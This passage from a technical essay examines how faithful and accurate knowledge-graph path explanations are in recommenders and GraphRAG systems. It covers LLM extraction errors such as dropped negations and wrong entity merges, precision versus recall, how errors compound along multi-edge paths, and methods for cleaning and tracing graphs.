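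Language models that act as judges face the same difficulty, as Wu and colleagues inadvertently show. To check their training examples, they asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 2,000 of them for correctness and quality. The average was 8.1 out of 10 for WebQSP and 7.4 for ComplexWebQuestions. People who checked 150 examples by hand found 86% and 83% of them, respectively, logically sound and factually correct. These are good scores for the study's purpose, which was to find sound reasoning for a model to learn from. But every example came from a model that had the correct answer before it wrote the first step, so all the reasoning was post hoc. Neither the judges nor the people marked the examples down for this. The judges' instructions gave them no reason to, and neither group could have told from the text that the reasoning was post hoc.

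Wording can also affect ratings. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, 14 language models rewrote PGPR's film paths, and all rewrites of the same path give the same cause. Readers may well prefer one rewrite to another, but that preference is about the writing, so a fluent rewrite can raise an unfaithful path's rating without making the path more faithful. Agreement between raters can also be poor, as it was when Raman and colleagues had people judge paths from true and corrupted graphs.

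Ratings therefore measure plausibility, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Researchers could give raters evidence of faithfulness by showing them what happens to the output when the cited facts change. For example, a participant could compare the recommendations before and after researchers remove the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Alien*, but a program could make that comparison just as well.

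### When a plausible path is good enough

A plausible explanation may serve someone choosing a film well. "Ridley Scott also directed this" is a fact Ana can check, and it bears on whether she will like *Blade Runner*. An accurate account of how two lists of 128 numbers produced a high score would be of no use to her. Participants in the path-quality questionnaire wanted recent and varied explanations, which are preferences unrelated to how the recommender works.

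*Beyond Factual Correctness* takes this view further. It selects paths by how well they fit a user's interests and treats a true path that doesn't suit the user as a failure. If Ana watched *Alien* for the science fiction and never notices who directed a film, the genre path is more helpful to her than the director path, even if the recommender relied on the director. If the purpose is to help the user, it doesn't matter that a program found the path after the recommendation was made, and user ratings are a reasonable test. A better test would be whether people who read the explanations enjoy the films they pick, since a persuasive explanation can also lead people to pick a bad film.

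The word "because" causes trouble. The usual template tells users that a film "is recommended to you because you watched" another one, which is a claim about the recommender. A service that can't support that claim could drop it and write "from the director of *Alien*" instead. This would help Ana choose just as well, and it would be true no matter how the film got onto her list.

The difference matters when a viewer wants to change her recommendations. Suppose she is tired of Ridley Scott, reads that *Blade Runner* was recommended because she watched *Alien*, and deletes *Alien* from her history. If the service ranks films by how often they were played this week, *Blade Runner* will still be at the top of her list tomorrow, probably with a different path as the explanation.

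## Errors in graphs extracted by language models, and how they reach the answer

Even a path that produced the output can mislead people, because one of its triples may be false. The risk is highest in GraphRAG, where a language model writes the triples from the texts it receives. The corruption tests damaged existing graphs on purpose, so the testers knew which facts they had changed, but there is no such record of extraction errors.

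### One sentence on its way to an answer

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LinearRAG*, give the example of the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity." The sentence is correct, since the prize committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect, but an extraction model may turn it into the triple (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity).

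Suppose another text in the same collection mentions that Hermann Minkowski taught Albert Einstein mathematics, and someone asks which theory won Minkowski's student a Nobel Prize. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *XGraphRAG*, surveyed 30 works on GraphRAG and found that they share a basic sequence of steps. The Einstein sentence would go through them like this:

1. **Split.** A program cuts the texts into chunks. If the sentence began with "he" and the cut fell just before it, the model might not know who "he" is.
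2. **Extract.** The language model reads each chunk separately and lists the entities and relations. Here it drops the "not".
3. **Merge.** The system combines entities that it takes to be the same. The two texts connect only if "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" become one node.
4. **Summarize.** Some systems group connected entities into topics and write a report on each, so the false fact may also appear there as ordinary prose.
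5. **Retrieve.** The system starts at Minkowski, goes to Einstein and arrives at the theory of relativity.
6. **Answer.** The language model answers "the theory of relativity".

The system can now explain that Minkowski taught Einstein, who won the Nobel Prize for relativity. Both triples are in the graph, so the path is graph-valid, and if the system got its answer by following them, the path is also faithful. The path gives no sign of uncertainty, because a bare triple has the same form whether the model copied a plain statement or misread a negated one.

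Merging can wrongly combine different entities or leave duplicates of the same one. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a graph with separate nodes for "LLMs", "LLM", "llms", "Large Language Models" and the Spanish "modelos de lenguaje grandes". Many systems merge names by comparing strings, which leaves such duplicates. If "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" remain separate nodes, the path from Minkowski breaks, and the user avoids the false answer only because of this second error.

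The opposite error is to merge different entities. Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) warn in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* that this introduces incorrect relations. For example, Alfred Einstein was a musicologist who revised the standard catalogue of Mozart's works. If a program merges him with Albert Einstein under "A. Einstein", a path can connect relativity to Mozart through triples that were all true before the merge.

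### The kinds of error

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, compared the graphs that five language models extracted, from the small Qwen-3-1.7B to GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They took 200 questions from each of three benchmarks and checked by hand whether each graph contained the relation needed at every step. Five patterns account for most of the errors that matter:

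| Pattern | Source text | What the model extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Over-generalized relation | Jeremy Renner received a nomination for the Academy Award for Best Actor | (Jeremy Renner, associated with, Academy Award for Best Actor) |
| Mis-bound relation | Karl Marx was born in Trier and studied in Bonn | (Trier, related to, Bonn) |
| Semantic flip | A report does not find that Drug A is associated with a higher risk of stroke | (Drug A, associated with, higher risk of stroke) |
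| Missing bridge | Apple designed the chip in the iPhone 13 | No triple connecting the chip to Apple |
| Dropped qualifier | Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 | (Elon Musk, founded, SpaceX) |

All five models made similar kinds of error, in different proportions. Categories this broad would probably fit most extractors, but the similarity suggests that switching to a better model reduces errors without eliminating any kind.

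Some of these errors are much easier to notice in a path than others. "Associated with" is vague enough to make a reader suspicious, but a flipped relation, as in the drug and Einstein examples, looks like any other fact. A missing bridge doesn't appear at all. Dropping "in 2002" is harmless unless the question is about dates, but dropping some other qualifiers changes what the sentence means. *A2RAG* (2026) warns that when a critical qualifier is missing, a system that relies only on its graph can return wrong answers that look structurally plausible.

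More errors appear when the system joins triples from different passages. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemGraphRAG*, a separate group from the one behind KG-TRACES, blame the habit of extracting from each chunk in isolation. They describe three kinds of conflict:

- Facts that exclude each other, such as Newton's birth in 1643 and in 1645.
- Facts from different times, such as Biden and Trump each being president of the United States, with no dates attached.
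- Facts at different levels of detail, such as someone's birth in Shanghai and in China.

The last two examples aren't really contradictions, because the statements about the presidents need dates and Shanghai is in China. Even the Newton case may not involve an extraction error. If one text gives his birth year as 1645, the triple matches its source and the source is wrong. Real collections can be harder to sort out, because two different years may both be correct. Newton was born in 1642 by the calendar England used at the time and in 1643 by the modern one, so a program that keeps only one year would delete a correct fact.

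### Why the published error rates don't compare

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, report one of the lowest error rates. Their research agent, DualGraph, builds a graph from web searches and uses it to decide what to search for next. Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, report a much worse figure for small models.

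| | Shi and colleagues | Kelesis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction model | GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 | Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
| Text | Notes that a language model took from web pages | Short stories about family relationships, from the CLUTRR benchmark |
| What they counted | Extracted triples that the evidence doesn't properly support | True facts that the model managed to extract |
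| Result | 2.4% of 6,014 triples | About 71% of the facts in a story, on average |

The two groups' figures, 2.4% and 29%, can't be compared as error rates. The first concerns precision, or how many of the extracted triples are wrong. The second concerns recall, or how many of the facts in the text made it into the graph. For a text with ten facts, an extractor that writes seven triples, all correct, has an error rate of zero and a recall of 70%. One that writes twelve triples, ten of them correct, has an error rate of 17% and a recall of 100%.

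The 2.4% therefore excludes anything DualGraph missed. It also excludes any mistakes the language model made earlier, when it condensed the web pages into notes. The figure combines three different problems. In 1.48% of triples, the relation was connected to the evidence but not directly stated in it, and later searches often confirmed it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted its direction or meaning. Shi and colleagues don't say whether people or a language model made these judgements.

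A dropped "not" would fall within the 0.27%, or about one triple in 370. Negated sentences are uncommon, so this rate could be low even if the model often gets them wrong. Someone asking about Einstein's prize would need to know the error rate for negated sentences alone.

Other rules for counting errors would miss the Einstein error. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) counts a subject or object as hallucinated if it can't be matched to the source text, and a relation as hallucinated if it isn't on a list of approved relations. These rules catch an extraction that changes a report's "27.1 billion" to "27.2 billion". But "Einstein" and "theory of relativity" both appear in the sentence, so if "won Nobel Prize for" is on the list, the false triple passes every check. The rules also flag "driven by" as a hallucination if it isn't on the list, even when those words are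 in the text.

Ma and colleagues use another unit, the reasoning step. They look only at the sentences needed to answer a question and count a missing relation as an error. The same graph could score badly on this measure and well on Shi and colleagues' measure.

### Three edges in a row

Rates per triple understate the problem for paths, since every edge has to be right. If each edge is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a path with *k* edges is right with probability *p*<sup>k</sup>. The two published figures give:

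| Edges in the path | All edges correct, at 97.6% precision | All edges present, at 71% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 71% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 36% |
| 4 | 91% | 25% |

So for three-edge paths, in the first case about 7% contain a bad triple, and in the second nearly two-thirds of the paths that should exist are incomplete.

Errors are rarely independent, though. The extractor may miss several facts at once in a chunk full of pronouns. If facts on the same path tend to be missed together, more paths are complete. At the extreme, the model extracts everything from 71% of the stories and nothing from the rest, so 71% of three-edge paths are complete. If no path loses more than one edge, only 13% are complete, because 3 × 29% = 87% of paths have a gap. At 97.6% precision, the same reasoning puts the share of paths with no false edges between 92.8% and 97.6%. Assuming independence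 hardly matters when errors are rare, but the 36% it gives for complete paths is little more than a midpoint guess.

Wrongly merging two entities violates the assumption of independent errors more severely. If Albert and Alfred Einstein share a node, every path from one man's facts to the other's is false, even though the model made a single mistake. A second route to an answer can also help less than expected. If errors were independent, having two separate three-edge routes instead of one would raise the chance that at least one is complete from 36% to 59%. But if both routes depend on sentences with the same awkward phrasing, the model may well misread both.

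The calculation also describes paths picked at random, but systems display the ones that reach an answer. Suppose 100 questions each have one true three-edge path, extraction preserves 36 of those paths, and false triples create a wrong path for 5 of the other 64 questions. Users then see 41 paths, of which 5 (12%) are wrong. Low recall increases the share of displayed paths that are false because it leaves fewer true ones.

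### From a bad graph to a bad answer

Kelesis and colleagues measured how extraction errors affect answers about the family stories. They trained a graph neural network to work out how two people are related from a graph of family ties. It answered 60.69% of the test questions correctly with the true facts, but only 24.88% with facts extracted by the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma. Some of this drop may have occurred because the network seems to have been trained only on true graphs, so graphs with errors were unfamiliar to it.

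The losses only loosely follow the compounding formula, which predicts that two-step questions should suffer least. Most of the language models that used extracted facts struggled to exceed 5% accuracy on those questions and did best at three or four steps. Kelesis and colleagues suggest that longer stories give the network a denser graph to work with. Accuracy fell sharply past four steps.

Extracted facts can also distract a language model that still has the original story. Gemma answered 13.45% of the questions correctly from the story alone, but only 1.64% when it also had the facts it had extracted itself. With a hint from the graph network, it reached 19.75%, and adding its own facts lowered that to 14.98%. Llama did about equally well with and without its extracted facts. Both models are very weak at this task. Gemma got only 15.55% even with the true facts, so these results are weak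 evidence of how a current large model would perform.

Ma and colleagues ran a more informative comparison. They changed only the model that built the graph, keeping the extraction prompt the same and using GPT-4o-mini to write every answer. The table shows F1 on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from several passages. CS-RAG is Ma and colleagues' own system.

| Retrieval system | Graph built by Qwen-3-1.7B | Graph built by Qwen-3-14B | Graph built by GPT-4o-mini |
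|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 4.8 | 14.8 | 26.9 |
| HippoRAG2 | 22.8 | 46.5 | 64.7 |
| GFM-RAG | 28.5 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| NeuroPath | 34.2 | 50.8 | 64.9 |
| CS-RAG | 66.4 | 68.0 | 69.8 |

A better graph nearly tripled HippoRAG2's score when the questions and the model writing the answers stayed the same. The gain was smaller on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the score rose from 47.8 to 60.3. Ma and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to that benchmark's more regular questions.

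To separate the effects of false facts from those of missing ones, they then damaged between 10% and 50% of eligible triples in the graphs that GPT-4o-mini had built. In one set of runs they made facts false, for instance by changing Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris, and in another they deleted connecting triples or qualifiers. Both kinds of damage lowered the scores of the four older systems, and the drop was generally steeper when the errors were within two hops of the entities in the question. A graph's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular answer, which depends more on whether the errors lie near the question.

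Zhuang and colleagues also blame extraction for the amount of irrelevant material that GraphRAG systems retrieve. On a medical benchmark, these systems found somewhat more of the evidence they needed than ordinary retrieval did, but only 36.86% to 54.61% of what they retrieved was relevant, compared with 62.87% for ordinary retrieval. Bad triples could well contribute, since a spurious link leads to irrelevant passages, but they can't be the whole explanation. HippoRAG2 also uses triples extracted by a language model, yet it scored 79% to 88% for relevance, depending on the type of question, in Wu and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. Its predecessor, HippoRAG, scored 42% to 52%, so how a system searches the graph evidently matters a good deal too.

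### Retrievers that tolerate poor graphs

CS-RAG lost only 3.4 points with the worst graph in the HotpotQA table, and the way it manages this matters for path explanations. A language model first breaks the question into steps. For each step, CS-RAG collects triples that might fit and converts their relevance scores into probabilities *p*<sub>c</sub> that add up to 1. It then calculates an effective number of candidates:

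*N* = 1 / Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup>

*N* is about 1.5 for probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, where one candidate clearly leads, and about 2.9 for 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. On HotpotQA, CS-RAG continues along the graph if *N* is at most 2 and otherwise looks for that step's answer in the original passages.

This test measures how clearly the ranking favours one candidate, not whether the candidate is true. If the false Einstein triple is the only one that fits, *N* is 1 and the step passes. But CS-RAG gives the final language model the passage the triple came from, not the triple itself. The model can read in that passage that Einstein did *not* win the prize for relativity, so it may answer correctly even though the path in the graph is wrong.

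With the weakest extractor's graph, only 15.6% of the steps on HotpotQA passed the test, compared with 61.5% with GPT-4o-mini's graph. CS-RAG tolerates a bad graph mostly by searching passages instead. This search is easier than searching a full corpus because the dataset supplies a set of passages for each question. The design is sensible for users, but a path explanation of one of these answers would describe, at best, how the system found the passages it read.

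Wu and colleagues provide different evidence that retrieval systems tolerate errors in the graph. They replaced the graphs in four other retrieval systems with one from their own system, MemGraphRAG, which is designed to build a consistent graph. All four improved on average, but by less than one point. HippoRAG went from 51.07 to 51.78 and HippoRAG2 from 56.77 to 56.96. The paper describes this as substantially strengthening the other systems, which overstates the gains. Either the new graph wasn't much better for these systems, or a better graph doesn't help them much.

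This seems to conflict with HippoRAG2's large gains in the HotpotQA table. The likely explanation is that the swap compared two decent graphs, both extracted by GPT-4o-mini. HippoRAG2 can apparently tolerate the errors of a competent extractor but not those of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

LinearRAG, proposed by Zhuang and colleagues, uses no extracted relations. Its graph has nodes for entities, sentences and passages, and an edge means only that a sentence or passage mentions an entity. To get from Minkowski to Einstein's prize, the program finds sentences that mention Minkowski and resemble the question, then repeats the search with the other entities in those sentences. It then ranks the passages and gives the best ones to the language model. The graph keeps the Einstein sentence word for word, so no step could drop the "not".

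LinearRAG, which has no named relations, averaged 57.15% across five benchmarks in Wu and colleagues' comparison, second only to MemGraphRAG's 59.25% and ahead of every other system that extracts relations. Edge names therefore probably contribute little to accuracy in tasks like these. As with the recommenders that kept their scores when relations were swapped, an explanation that relies on an edge's wording may give that wording more importance than the system did.

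### Cleaning the graph

The simplest repair is to delete triples. Wu and colleagues classify each triple by its pattern, such as (person, born in, country), and keep only those whose pattern appears often enough. In a medical graph, this removes the fact that a patient prefers tea to coffee. Deleting the 40% of triples with the rarest patterns raised accuracy slightly in a preliminary test, from 64.85% to 65.28%. A large part of the graph was therefore unnecessary, but the filter selects for relevance and can miss false triples. The false Einstein triple has a normal pattern, so it would almost certainly stay in a collection about physicists.

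Zheng and colleagues remove duplicate entities and doubtful triples. Their program first shortlists entities that might be the same, for example because they have the same type or share neighbours. It then compares their embeddings and groups pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Separately, it uses a language model to evaluate the triples and removes low-quality ones. The graphs shrank by about 40%, and four GraphRAG systems did better with the smaller graphs on four question-answering benchmarks.

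They also tested three ways of handling duplicates. The program can merge them into a single node, keep them separate and connect them with "synonym" edges, or move all their relations to one node and keep synonym edges to the others. Simple merging often gave better answers than adding synonym edges. However, synonym edges help someone checking a path because they show the guess that two names belong to the same entity, which simple merging hides.

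Filters work on errors one at a time, while MemGraphRAG uses a shared memory to compare facts from different passages as it builds the graph. When a new triple arrives, one language-model agent looks for similar or conflicting triples. If there are any, a second agent rereads the source passages and selects which triples to keep, merge or correct. In the Newton example, the second agent keeps 1643. Without this step, MemGraphRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 69.40% to 66.95%.

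This procedure could catch the Einstein error, but only if another passage mentions the photoelectric effect. The second agent would then reread the original sentence and could detect the "not". A false fact that appears once, with nothing similar nearby, never triggers the check.

DualGraph similarly corrects its graph as new search results come in. It first extracted the claim that misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media exacerbates legal barriers for transgender people, then changed "exacerbates" to "results from" after further searches. Only seven of the 6,014 triples were faulty and used to steer a search before any correction. This low count is reassuring for DualGraph because it writes its reports from the collected evidence rather than from triples. In a system that answers directly from its graph, faulty triples can enter the answer without steering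 a search.

Another approach is to train the extractor to produce graphs that lead to better answers, as *AutoGraph-R1* (2025) does with reinforcement learning. When the graph served only as an index for finding text, F1 rose by 1.5 to 2 points on average. The method optimizes the graph's usefulness for answering, which does not guarantee that its triples are accurate. This is a concern because, in the corruption tests, learned replacements preserved much of a model's accuracy with relations that made little sense to people.

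### Following a wrong answer back to the text

Links from triples to their sources make errors easier to find. In TRACE-KG, a system that Abolhasani and colleagues built for technical documents, each relation comes with an excerpt that is supposed to justify it, a link to the source, a confidence score and any conditions under which it holds. The extractor is allowed to connect entities only if they appear in the same chunk of text. A language model proposes merges and other edits, but an ordinary program checks their format, carries them out and logs them, so an engineer can find out when "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" became one node.

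The conditions can preserve "in 2002" or "only at high pressure", which a plain triple would lose. They cover time, place, operating conditions, uncertainty and cause, but not negation, so the Einstein sentence could still be extracted incorrectly. Abolhasani and colleagues acknowledge that their controls make facts open to inspection but don't guarantee that they are correct.

Most systems do not track a triple's quality once it is in the graph. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to passing a quality signal for each triple on to retrieval and the final prompt. Without that signal, the prompt presents well-supported and doubtful facts to the language model in the same way. *TRIAGE* (2026) similarly argues that extraction failures in current GraphRAG systems go unnoticed until they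 lead to a wrong answer, and proposes measurements for each stage.

Developers can use XGraphRAG (not to be confused with XGRAG, the removal method) to work backwards from a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues demonstrate it on a collection of news articles. The question is which body had dealt with misinformation about the Israel–Hamas conflict and was enforcing several digital laws. The question-answering system answered "Meta" instead of the European Commission.

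The developer first compares the evidence behind the wrong answer with the evidence needed for the right one. The European Commission has a node in the graph, but no edge to Israel or Hamas. XGraphRAG shows that the system merged this node from 11 mentions, and that the mention in the relevant passage has an empty description. The model extracted no relation from that passage, apparently because of a change of subject and a pronoun. Another passage explicitly states that the Commission enforces the laws, but the model didn't extract that relation either.

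Wang and colleagues had 14 engineers and other specialists diagnose errors like these with XGraphRAG and with Kotaemon, an existing tool that displays the retrieved part of the graph. The participants were faster and more accurate with XGraphRAG. One of the six tasks favored XGraphRAG because it involved inspecting what the language model did during extraction, and Kotaemon has no feature for that.

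XGraphRAG requires a developer to supply the correct answer and the passages that support it, so it helps with known failures but not with new questions whose answers nobody has checked. It also uses a language model to reconstruct which evidence each step of the answer relied on, so that part of the trace may itself be a post hoc explanation. The links from a node to its mentions and from a mention to its passage are more reliable, because the program recorded them while building the graph.

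### Faithful to the system, false to the source

The path from Minkowski to Einstein to relativity would do well on most of the tests described earlier. Removing the false triple would probably change the answer, and keeping only the two triples on the path would preserve it. As with the false triple about James Cameron, the explanation can be faithful even though the answer is wrong, and no test that uses only the graph can reveal the error.

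A knowledge-graph path doesn't show how its edges were extracted from text. A neural network produced those edges by interpreting sentences before the system looked any of them up, and that interpretation is at least as opaque as the embedding scores in a recommender. If the service displays only the path, it presents the result of that interpretation as plain fact. People may trust the claim more than they would in a chatbot's prose, since the path seems to come from a database.

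False edges are easy to expose if the system has kept its links to the text. The service could print the sentence the model took the triple from under "won Nobel Prize for", and most readers would see the problem at once. This works less well for a bad merge, which treats two people as one, because each sentence still supports its own edge. It doesn't work at all for missing facts. A reader shown the source text for "Meta" still wouldn't have known that the model had skipped the passage about the European Commission.
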